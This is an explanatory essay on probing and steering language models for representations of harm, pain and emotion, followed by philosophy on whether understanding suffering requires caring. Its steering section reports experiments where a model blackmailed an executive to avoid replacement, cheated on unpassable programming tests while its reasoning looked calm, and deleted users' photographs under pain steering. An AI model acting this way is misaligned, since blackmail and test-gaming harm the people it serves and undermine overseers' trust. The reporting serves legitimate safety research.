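Suppose a probe gives three harm sentences scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 1.2, and three controls scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Pairing each harm sentence with each control makes nine pairs. The harm sentence scores higher in every pair except the one that compares 1.2 with 1.5. The probe therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give about 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

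The AUC depends heavily on the controls. If the researchers replaced the control that scored 1.5 with one that scored 0.2, such as a bland sentence about a train, the AUC would rise to 1 even though the probe hadn't changed. Two studies' AUCs are therefore comparable only if their controls are about equally hard.

A high AUC on held-out sentences shows that the activations differ between the two sets, but not that the difference is about harm or that the model uses it.

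### Topic and vocabulary

The simplest way to tell sentences about pain from others is by their words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined a probe that identified positive film reviews and found that part of its signal came from superlatives and other strong words of praise. The same part of the model responded when those words appeared inside proper names. A harm probe could similarly respond to "burn" in the name of a Scottish village.

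Researchers can check for this by building the same probe without the language model. They represent each sentence by the average of fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stay the same for each word in any context. Averaging discards word order, so "The guard hit the prisoner" and "The prisoner hit the guard" get identical scores. If this simple probe did as well as the one built from a model's activations, there would be no evidence that the model had done more than register the words. When Tagliabue and colleagues tried it on their pain sentences, it reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on held-out data, so an AUC of 0.85 from a model's activations may reflect only vocabulary.

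Sentences with misleading wording are a harder test for a probe. "The comedian killed last night" uses a violent word for something harmless, and "They left the light on for forty days" describes harm in ordinary words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used this kind of test for another concept, the capabilities a model needs to answer a request. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes of one model's activations were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for probes that used only the text.

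Negation is another good test. "The dentist drilled and I felt all of it" and "The dentist drilled and I felt none of it" share a topic and differ by one word, but a probe for suffering should score the second much lower. If the probe is meant to detect harm in the broad sense, the researcher would also have to specify whether the drilling damaged anything.

In another test that kept the wording almost constant, Sofroniew and colleagues varied the number of milligrams of Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. These messages could not be told apart by checking for alarming words. To respond differently to them, a probe has to use information about what the dose would do.

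### Probes that learn the answers themselves

Some probes are small neural networks, which can learn complicated rules from examples. Such a probe may learn to compute the answers itself from activations that only identify the words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a number. A probe can succeed at this second task, the control task, only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as the difference between the two results:

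selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighs up the numbers and adds them) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network is almost as accurate on random labels. Measuring selectivity, the gap between these two accuracies, can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify from it.

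For harm, researchers could give random labels to situations, such as burns, bus journeys and funerals, and test the probe on new sentences about the same situations. They could also shuffle the real labels within a topic, such as among all the hospital sentences. If a harm probe did just as well after this shuffle, it would be detecting hospitals rather than harm. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control on models working through problems in steps. Its researchers suspected that the probes might only be detecting which step an activation came from, so they shuffled the labels among activations from the same step and subtracted the resulting AUC from the real one.

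Critics have found faults with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they reward pure memorising and don't look much like language. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe appeared to be the least selective of those tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain what a control task requires, such as the identity of each word, so a probe's success on the task needn't come entirely from its own learning.

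Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't refute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says that we then can't tell whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which is longer if the probe has to memorise its answers.

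A difference-of-means probe is less able to memorise its training data than a neural network, which is one reason to prefer it. It can still pick up on topic rather than harm, so it is also worth testing with shuffled labels.

### Whether the model uses the information

A model's activations may contain information that has no effect on what it writes. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a probe that used the activations of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from lies with 94% accuracy. It concludes that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed the right one, in which case the information was present but didn't determine the answer.

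To check whether the model uses the information, as Harding requires, researchers can steer it by adding the direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αŵ

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the worked example, steering with α = 2 moves a neutral sentence from (1, 1) to (3, 1), well into the region of the painful sentences. If the model then continues a story about a train journey by having a passenger cry out, the direction can affect what it writes about suffering.

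Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so the same steering strength α can overwhelm one model and barely affect another. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state the strength relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that steerability appeared to change with model size because the strength was arbitrary and set in raw units. When the researchers chose the strength on held-out data instead, steering worked at every size and they detected no trend.

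Steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes what it writes, and steering it strongly enough produces nonsense. Researchers usually check for this by also steering with random directions of the same length. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a panel of five models to judge which emotion steered text expressed. When the text was steered with a randomly chosen feature, the panel reported "confusion" in six of seven cases because the text was incoherent. Without this check, that incoherence might have been mistaken for evidence of a representation of confusion.

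Comparing the harm direction with one random direction is not enough, because the random one might happen to have little effect. With a hundred, researchers can count how many have an effect as large as the harm direction's. If the harm direction were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect of the 101 only about once in 101 attempts. Tagliabue and colleagues began with ten random directions and later added a hundred.

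Directions of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Ferrara rescaled the random directions until they changed the model's next-word predictions about as much as the pain direction did. Researchers should also steer with directions for related concepts such as fear and sadness, to check whether any unpleasant direction would have the same effect.

Steering shows that adding a direction can change the output. To find out whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, researchers remove it:

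h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ

In the example, this moves the painful sentence from (2.5, 0) to (0, 0). If the model then stopped treating the prisoner's account as one of suffering but still summarised recipes as well as before, that would be strong evidence that it had been using the direction.

When removing a representation changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The model may hold the same information in another form, or the test may not have required that information. Tagliabue and colleagues caution that the second explanation may apply to their own removal experiments, because their models showed no distress on neutral prompts before the removal.

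To test Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong, researchers could look for a case where a surgeon's incision scored as an assault. They could then check whether the model wrote about the patient as a victim, and whether it stopped doing so when they lowered the score.

### Whose harm it is

"I burned my hand" and "She burned her hand" describe the same injury in different people. A probe built from first-person sentences may partly detect the word "I". If it gives both sentences the same score, it detects something about burns in general but not who was burned.

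Researchers can separate these possibilities by writing both the harm sentences and the controls in each grammatical person and comparing the gaps:

(first-person harm − first-person control) − (third-person harm − third-person control)

Suppose the average scores for harm and control passages are 3.0 and 1.0 in the first person, and 2.0 and 0.5 in the third. The gaps are 2.0 and 1.5, so the direction detects harm in both, and the 0.5 difference between the gaps reflects who suffers it. Comparing 3.0 with 2.0 directly would give a difference of 1.0, but half of that also appears in the controls and so is unrelated to harm.

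Another check is to change the target of an action. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote a user's insults to the model so that the user insulted himself instead, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". Ferrara used identical insults with three different targets (the assistant, a coworker and the user) and compared each with neutral requests in the same setting. He found that the target with the highest score depended on the layer, so a claim about whose harm a model represents needs evidence from more than one layer.

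Even a clear difference in scores between targets can be ambiguous. If the assistant is insulted and researchers read the activation just before it replies, the assistant is both the target and the next to speak, so the score might track either role.

### What a successful probe would show

If a probe passed all these checks, how much it showed would depend on which of the four questions about the prisoner the researchers were asking.

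A good probe could come close to settling whether a model recognises harm. Researchers would have to look for harm in the broad sense, building the direction from thefts, injuries and betrayals and testing it on a different kind of case, such as a nephew secretly altering a will. The model would represent harm by Harding's criteria if the wrong name on the prisoner's order scored high even in a version where he never found out, and if removing the direction stopped the model from treating the wrong name as a harm. Injustice would need its own controls, such as comparing a house that a neighbour burns down with one that lightning burns down.

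Causes are relations between events, so a single score can't show that a model understands how harm comes about. Researchers would need pairs of stories that differ in one cause, such as one in which the light in the cell stays on all night and one in which the guards switch it off at ten. If copying the activations for the light from the second story into the first made the model stop predicting sleeplessness, that would be evidence that the model was using the light to predict the loss of sleep. Each such test would cover only one of the many causal links in an account like the prisoner's.

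To test whether a model cares about harm, researchers must check whether the direction affects what the model does for someone, as well as what it writes about. If removing the direction made an assistant more willing to draw up the timetable that keeps a prisoner alone for 23 hours a day, the information had been holding the assistant back. But using the information doesn't establish caring, since a torturer uses it too. The researchers would also have to show that the model treats the information as a reason against causing harm, and that steering hadn't just made its choices erratic.

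A probe finds whatever separates sentences that people have labelled as painful from other sentences, so it cannot settle whether a model knows what suffering is like. Mary could have sorted those sentences correctly before she ever felt pain, and her brain would presumably have responded differently to the two groups. A classifier trained on scans of her brain could therefore have succeeded both before and after her accident.

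Steering, or changing a model's internal activations as it runs, doesn't show whether the model feels pain. If a surgeon stimulated the brain of someone who has felt pain and she said "That hurts", her words would be good evidence that she was in pain, because she can recognise the feeling. A model has learned from text how people describe pain, so it might produce the same words whether or not it felt anything.

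If David Lewis is right that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, probes could provide some indirect evidence that a model has this knowledge. They might show that it reuses one internal state when it describes an unfamiliar pain, predicts how a patient will react and compares two injuries. A person does something similar by imagining the pain, but Cath holds that imagining it well also involves sharing some of its felt qualities. Researchers can measure how far an activation lies along a direction, but they can't tell from that measurement whether the state has any felt qualities.

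## What probes have found about emotion and pain

Two studies from 2026 used these methods to look for emotion and pain inside language models, and a third tested whether models can report a pain state that a researcher has added. Sofroniew and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tagliabue and colleagues studied 25 models whose weights anyone can download, and Ferrara tested three of those. None of these models is at the frontier now, though Sonnet 4.5 was when Anthropic studied it. The open models have at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger or newer models might give different results.

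### Emotions that the text does not name

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They built one direction per emotion from these stories, using the average over all the emotions as the control. Since the model wrote the stories, the directions reflect what it associates with each emotion, which may differ from what people feel.

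Even when messages described a situation without naming a feeling, those about a loss scored high on the "sad" direction and those about a threat scored high on "afraid". These messages still contain words that hint at the emotion, so a test that varies only a user's dose of Tylenol is more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose increased to life-threatening levels.

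In another version, the user says he feels great, his pain is gone, and he would like help getting more of the drug. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. Early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the score on "terrified" was higher for the larger dose, even while the model was still processing the user's cheerful message. The score therefore can't reflect the mood he expressed, and the researchers interpret it as the model's assessment of his situation. This is probably their most useful result on whether models recognise harm, because the user doesn't know he is in danger and nothing he says about his feelings would reveal it. But the test used a direction for terror, so it doesn't show that the model would react in the same way to a harm that nobody would find frightening, such as a secretly altered will.

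Context also changed the scores in other ways. In early layers, the emotion word scored about as high when a user said he was not feeling the emotion as when he said he was. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had fallen to nearly zero. In one transcript, a user asked for features that would get young, low-income players of a mobile game to spend more. The "angry" score stayed high while the model listed how this would exploit them. The researchers picked that transcript from those that scored highest for anger, so it illustrates what the direction can detect but doesn't show how often such requests raise the score.

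These representations seem to come mostly from the first stage of training. When the researchers applied the same directions to the base model, its scores correlated with the finished assistant's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Later training raised the scores for subdued emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic".

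### Whose emotion a model tracks

When a user describes something painful, the fitting emotion for the assistant's reply may differ from the user's own. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the two should differ, such as one from a user who has just put all his retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message were barely correlated with scores just before the assistant's reply (0.11). The scores just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message, so they mostly reflect what the assistant is about to express. The "loving" score rose just before the reply in every conversation, whatever the user was feeling.

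The researchers then generated dialogues between a person and an assistant, assigning each a random emotion. From these they built one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the listener's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so a probe for the speaker's fear would hardly detect the listener's. The results were similar whether the speaker was the person or the assistant, and when the researchers renamed them "Person 1" and "Person 2". Sonnet 4.5 seems to distinguish the current speaker from the listener without keeping a special set of directions for the assistant's own emotions, though the researchers can't rule out that they missed one.

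The researchers also found no lasting record of anyone's emotional state. If the assistant writes a story, the scores follow the character's emotions until the story ends. To look for something more permanent, they trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It had to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. On new dialogues of the same types, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time. But its highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents contained little emotion, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

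The model can still recover a character's emotion from earlier text. If a passage says that one friend is calm and another is afraid, and a later sentence mentions one of them again, the later layers represent that friend's emotion again. So a model processing the prisoner's account might show no sign of his fear in a sentence about the clerk, then show it again when the text returns to him. A low score at one point in a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information about someone's suffering.

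### A direction for pain

Tagliabue and colleagues looked more specifically for pain, a word they use broadly to cover physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and prolonged confusion or failure. Their 25 models, 11 of them base models, came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and had between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters.

In every model, they found a direction that separated the pain sentences from the controls.

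| Sentences | AUC on the sentences used to build the direction | AUC on held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Freely worded | 0.93–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Written to a template | 0.87–0.98 | 0.85–0.94 |

The smallest models did about as well as the largest, and base models did about as well as assistants. Training to predict text is therefore enough to produce the direction, without later training to sound sympathetic.

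Much of this separation must come from vocabulary, since averaged word vectors alone reached 0.84 to 0.88 on the freely worded sentences. Other results are harder to explain by vocabulary. The direction built from the template sentences had a similarity of 0.61 to the one built from the freely worded sentences in the language models, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 in the word vectors (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles). Adding the direction to a model's final layer would also favour words for pain in other languages, including *pijn*, *douleur* and *Schmerz*.

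To separate pain from injury, the researchers wrote "numb" sentences, which describe an injury but state that the person feels nothing. Pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the average for the original sentences, while numb sentences ranged from 0.4 below that average to 0.3 above it. In every model, the numb sentences scored lower than the pain sentences but higher than all the other controls. When the models completed the numb sentences, they tended to write "nothing", though they still gave the word "pain" about 50 times the probability it had after an ordinary control. So the direction mainly tracks felt pain, but it also responds somewhat to injury. Tracking felt pain is appropriate for a probe for suffering, but it makes the direction a poor detector of harm in the broad sense, since a botched operation on a numbed hand would probably get a low score.

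The measured similarity between pain and other unpleasant states depends on the comparison. With the researchers' usual method, which subtracts the frightening and unpleasant controls, the pain direction's similarity was only 0.12 to fear and 0.21 to negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust). When they built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The models evidently represent pain partly through something it shares with fear and anger, perhaps that the situation is bad, and the usual method removes this shared part to leave what is particular to pain.

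Scores along the direction also depended on who was in pain. Third-person pain sentences scored much lower than first-person ones, averaging −0.07 compared with +0.84. Word vectors mostly showed no such drop. Third-person pain sentences were still easy to tell from controls, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98, so the models did have information about other people's pain.

### Harm to the model and a user's suffering

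Tagliabue and colleagues next tested 420 short conversations. In some, the user mistreated or pressured the model, for example by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work, threatening to shut it down, or gaslighting it. In others, the user was grieving, abused, in shock, in a psychological crisis or in physical pain. The rest were neutral. A later control added 60 messages that praised, comforted or reassured the model. They read the activation just before the reply and scored it relative to the average for the 420 conversations, so 0 means average.

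| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Kind words to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |

On the pain direction, harm aimed at the model scored higher than a user's suffering in all 25 models. On the other three directions, the user's suffering scored higher on average. Conversations with users in physical pain, for example from a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored −1.43 on the pain direction, the lowest of all 21 conversation types and below casual chat.

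The low pain score for the kidney stone conversation doesn't show that the models failed to represent the user's pain. The score comes from just before the assistant replies, when activations in Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflected the coming reply, and a reply recommending a doctor wouldn't express the assistant's own pain. If the open models also have separate directions for the other speaker's emotions, a direction built largely from first-person sentences would miss the user's pain even if the model represented it well. Vocabulary may also have lowered the score, since conversations about physical pain ranked near the bottom with word vectors too. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the raised scores for fear and negative emotion as a sign that the models recognise the user's situation as distressing.

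### The dispute over whose pain it is

The paper's title calls what the models represent "self-directed harm", and this claim has drawn the most criticism. Ferrara describes a public release of a modified Qwen3.5-4B whose makers had removed the pain direction. They argued that this direction only marks a text as being about pain, no matter who has it. They reported that the directions for first-person and third-person pain were nearly the same, and that insults aimed at the model did not activate the pain direction.

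Ferrara tested both claims on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. The first-person and third-person directions had similarities of 0.63 to 0.73, so they mostly detect the same thing. But first-person pain scored about twice as far above its controls as third-person pain did. The change in pronoun explains only a little of this difference. The pain direction separated first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, but it separated first-person from third-person control sentences with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.63.

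To test the claim about insults, he aimed 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker and the user in turn. Contrary to the release, insults to the assistant scored far above neutral requests in all three models. But at the late layer where he had built the direction, the same words scored even higher when aimed at the coworker or the user, the opposite of what "self-directed" implies.

When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, the ranking of harms changed with depth. Harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 15 of the 64 layers in the larger Qwen model, 6 of 28 in the smaller one and 3 of 32 in Llama, mostly in the early and middle layers. At the middle layers where Tagliabue and colleagues had read their conversations, harm to the assistant in Ferrara's sentences ranked first in the smaller Qwen model and tied with harm to the coworker in the larger Qwen model and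 Llama.

The two studies also compared different things. Tagliabue and colleagues compared abuse of the model with a user's grief or illness, so both the victim and the kind of harm changed. Ferrara kept the words the same and changed only the target and its setting, which better isolates the effect of who is harmed. However, he used only 20 sentences, which he wrote himself, and one setting for each target.

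In the version of their paper dated 31 October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues report several controls that answer parts of the criticism:

- **Word associations.** The gap between harm to the model and a user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models. In four sets of word vectors it ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.
- **The word "you".** Users addressed the kind messages to the model too, and these scored close to 0, well below the abusive ones.
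- **The wording of the insults.** When the user aimed the same abuse at himself, the pain score lost about half of its rise above the neutral conversations.
- **Roles.** The researchers gave the assistant all the user's lines and took the reading just before the user's reply. Harm to the person about to reply still scored +0.46, and the other speaker's suffering −0.52.
- **Characters.** Telling the model that it was Marie Curie, a talking teapot or one of seven other characters made little difference.
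- **Fiction.** When each message became a line that one character says to another in a novel, the gap fell to about a fifth of its former size.

The first three controls make it unlikely that the result comes from wording alone. They don't show that the target accounts for the whole gap, because half of the rise remained when nobody was abusing the model. A user who berates himself may also seem to be suffering, which could lower the score for a different reason.

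If the role swap gives the same result for the user's turn as for the assistant's, the direction may instead track harm to whoever was just addressed and speaks next. This would fit the finding that Sonnet 4.5 distinguishes the present speaker from the other one. Tagliabue and colleagues consider this possibility but don't think their tests settle it, partly because they couldn't tell whether the models had taken on the characters. On present evidence, this description fits the direction better than "harm to the model", though in late layers it too fails on Ferrara's sentences.

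### Harm to other people

Whether a model grasps what happened to the prisoner depends more on how it represents harm to other people than on how it represents harm to itself. The results on harm to others are encouraging but scattered. Models distinguish third-person pain from controls almost perfectly. An insult to a coworker registers on the pain direction, strongly in late layers. A user's grief registers on the directions for fear, sadness and negative emotion, and an overdose that the user is pleased about registers as terror.

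A model may therefore have no single representation of harm. Information about a harm could be spread over several directions, and the direction that shows it most clearly could depend on who is harmed, how, and which layer and word the researcher examines. A developer who monitored only the pain direction just before each reply would rate a user with a kidney stone as less of a concern than one making small talk.

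But nobody in these studies built a direction for harm in the broad sense, which includes harms that people don't feel. Pain is highly similar to fear and negative emotion when all are compared with neutral sentences, so they may share a component. In Sonnet 4.5, the 171 emotion directions also differ mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. A model might represent that something bad is happening separately from what kind of bad thing it is. The forty days in the prisoner's account would probably register on some of these directions, but it is unknown whether the wrong name on the order would register on any of them.

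### What steering with emotions and pain does

The emotion directions affect what Sonnet 4.5 does as well as what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and used these choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

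In another test, the model plays an assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't come from unpleasant states in general.

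The model was given programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" vector was subtracted most strongly and about 70% of the time when the vector was added most strongly. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning was calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

The effects of subtracting these representations are good evidence that the model was already using them, as Harding's test requires. The evidence for pain is weaker. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain directions, replies to abusive users changed noticeably in only one of the 25 models.

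Adding the pain direction clearly changes what models write. All 25 models received neutral openings, such as putting receipts in a drawer, that ended in "I feel:". At low strengths, they wrote about discomfort or suffocation. As the strength increased, they wrote that they were worthless, unloved or failures, and eventually they repeated themselves or produced nonsense. The order was the same in every model, but the strength at which each one broke down differed.

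The completions hardly ever mentioned a body. The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of the assistants' completions and 0.8% of the base models'. In Ferrara's smaller check on Llama, none of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain either. All ten completions under the strongest pain steering he tried contained words such as "guilty" or "stupid".

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may matter less in the training text, or that a system with no body to protect has less use for representing it. People who think experience is required could take the missing bodily language as support, since a burn or a broken arm is the plainest example of human pain. The method may also have favoured other kinds of pain, because only one of the five kinds in the researchers' sentences was physical and "I feel:" invites the name of an emotion.

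### Pain states that models do not report

Ferrara tested whether models steered toward pain would report it when asked. He added the directions for pain, sadness and fear, and some random ones, while models answered ordinary questions. He then asked what, if anything, had changed, and included "pain" and "nothing" among the possible answers. Steering also alters the text of the model's answer, which could reveal the state. He therefore repeated each question with the altered answer in place but no steering, to test what the model could infer from the text alone.

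Qwen2.5-32B named the added pain in none of 2,880 trials. The 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models never named it in 35 of the 36 combinations of model version, question wording and steering strength tested. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 when it had only the altered text.

The information was still present in the activations just before the report, where a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The same method reached only 58% to 77% accuracy from the altered text alone.

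The models might have failed to report the state because it had ended by the time Ferrara asked, so he also kept the steering on while they answered. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no version of any model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports, but it also did so in 38% of its judgments of a neutral passage by someone else, so the steering was affecting its writing about emotion in general. Unsteered models that were shown the steered answers as another writer's work identified pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the version.

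Ferrara trained a small add-on that enabled models to make the report, and they named the added state correctly on every new task. But when he trained add-ons on some directions and tested them on others, using the same wording as in training, the models named at most 6% of the unfamiliar states correctly and often mislabeled sadness as pain. The models may have learned labels for particular directions without gaining a general ability to describe their internal states.

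These failures concern a state inside the model, not its ability to tell from a user's words that the user is in pain. They are still a reason to distrust interviews as a way of finding out what a model represents, because an assistant's statement that nothing is affecting it doesn't rule out a state that is changing what it does.

### The button task

Tagliabue and colleagues showed how large such a change can be with a task modelled on studies of animals that choose painkillers. They trained three Qwen 2.5 assistants to stop insisting that an AI has no feelings, then steered them with the pain direction and had them choose between two buttons. In the original version, one button was supposed to relieve the model's pain but also did some damage, such as deleting a user's photographs of their children. The two larger models almost never pressed these harmful buttons without steering, but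 often did with it.

Later controls count against interpreting this as a model escaping pain at other people's expense. The steered 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the photographs 55% of the time when it was promised relief for pressing the button, and 75% of the time when it was promised nothing. When relief had no drawbacks and harmed nobody, the steered model pressed the button less often than the unsteered model did (56% compared with 86%).

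The table shows how often this model chose the harmful option under different kinds of steering.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
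| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before and almost never chose to send the user a false answer, so steering had not simply made it incoherent. The researchers also tried 100 random directions on four such choices. On each choice, at most five directions produced as many harmful presses as pain did.

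Ferrara repeated the choice between the photographs and the lamp and got nearly the same result. The model deleted the photographs in 83% of trials under pain and 16% under sadness. The model without the special training deleted them in 80% and 29%, so the training isn't responsible for the effect. That version never reported being in pain after its harmful choices in the original task.

The effect is fragile in other ways. Ferrara found that the order of the descriptions changed how often the untrained model pressed the button that promised relief and deleted the photographs. The model pressed it 92% of the time when its description came first and 16% when it came second. Tagliabue and colleagues report that most choices hardly changed at half their steering strength, and that at one and a half times that strength, choices depended on the order of the buttons. Unsteered models also never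 pressed the harmful button in 560 choices that followed conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit them.

When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the unsteered model always gave opposite answers, but the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts. Its choices therefore don't show that it preferred harm. Something about that button, possibly just the emotional wording, led the model to name it in answer to either question. Still, the steered model deleted the photographs instead of the spam 94% of the time, so it must have registered some difference between them. Before steering, that difference had kept the model from deleting the photographs.

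## Whether understanding harm requires caring about it

Some philosophers claim that anyone who fully understands that another person is suffering will be against it, so whoever enjoys the suffering or is indifferent to it hasn't fully understood it. A practised torturer seems to be a counterexample, someone who knows exactly how a harm feels and doesn't mind it. If the philosophers are right, a language model that recognised harm but ignored it would lack some understanding as well as a motive.

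### The argument about the sadist

The test case is an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who vividly understands his victims' suffering and enjoys it more because he understands it. The argument that such a person is impossible has three steps.

1. Nobody can like their own suffering, or be neutral about it, while feeling all of it. Suffering here means a person's whole experience at a given moment, which is unpleasant to a particular degree. If a grieving man came to like his grief, he would feel less bad overall, and would no longer have the suffering he started with.
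2. To understand someone else's suffering fully, a person must represent it by feeling something like it at that moment.
3. So if Caligula fully understands his victim's suffering, he can't also delight in it. The delight would make his own feeling less unpleasant, and it would no longer match his victim's.

A possible objection to the first step is that disliking one's suffering also changes it, by making it worse. Defenders answer that suffering already includes an aversion to itself, so disliking it adds nothing.

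Defenders support the second step with another story about Mary. She leaves her room, sees a blue sky, goes back inside and forgets what blue looks like. She seems to understand blue less well than she did outdoors, until a vivid memory of the sky returns. Understanding that another person is having an experience takes more than a vivid memory. Suppose Job bites into a mealy apple, and two friends remember what that is like. Eliphaz recalls the texture and tells himself in words that Job is feeling it. Bildad uses the memory itself to represent what Job is feeling, as when a reader absorbed in a biography feels along with its subject. Defenders think Bildad understands Job's situation better, because Eliphaz could have his thought with only a dim sense that other people have experiences at all.

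The second step sets a very high standard for full understanding. A nurse working out the right dose of morphine may not be simulating her patient's pain. By this standard she doesn't fully understand that he is in pain, though she understands it well enough to relieve it. Defenders accept that people don't need full understanding for most purposes.

The third step is also open to doubt. Remembering a toothache is much milder than having one, yet someone can know from the memory how bad the toothache was. If a slight pang can represent agony, Caligula could feel the pang and the delight together. Defenders reply that the delight would still lower the overall unpleasantness, and that if the pang were confined to a separate part of his mind, only that part would understand. But the overall feeling matters only if Caligula represents his victim's suffering by everything he feels at that moment.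 He might represent it by the pang alone while being fully aware of both the pang and the delight.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows less than it seems to. It covers only people who form some attitude to the suffering, so it doesn't apply to a system that forms none. A person can also be against someone's suffering and still cause it. For example, a torturer could hate what his prisoner is going through and carry on because he wants a confession.

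The second step matters most for language models. It implies that a model that feels nothing does not fully understand suffering, whether it protects the prisoner or ignores him. Neither indifference nor apparent kindness would therefore be evidence of how fully the model understands suffering.

### People who recognise distress and are not moved

Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and a lack of remorse, is the closest real example of understanding harm without caring about it. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* (Bufalari and Ionta, 2013) reviews clinical studies which indicate that psychopaths work out what other people think and feel about as well as anyone, if not better, but lack the usual emotional reactions and sympathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is representing another person's state of mind,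 from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling.

A defender of the strong claim can say that psychopaths are in Eliphaz's position. They can tell that a woman is frightened, but they don't feel anything that stands for her fear. This may well be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. If psychopaths predict what the woman will do, say what would calm her and explain why she is afraid, the only sign that they don't understand her is that they aren't moved. Someone who doubts that understanding entails caring will want a sign that doesn't presuppose the answer, such as worse predictions.

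Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people (less able to feel pleasure and pain) and that this contributes to their indifference. She cites evidence that the more tolerant of pain psychopaths are, the more callous they tend to be. But how much pain people feel is a poor guide to how much they care about other people's pain. The patients Danziger tested, who feel no physical pain, could judge and empathise with others' pain, and Galli's participants with chronic pain reported less concern for others than healthy people did.

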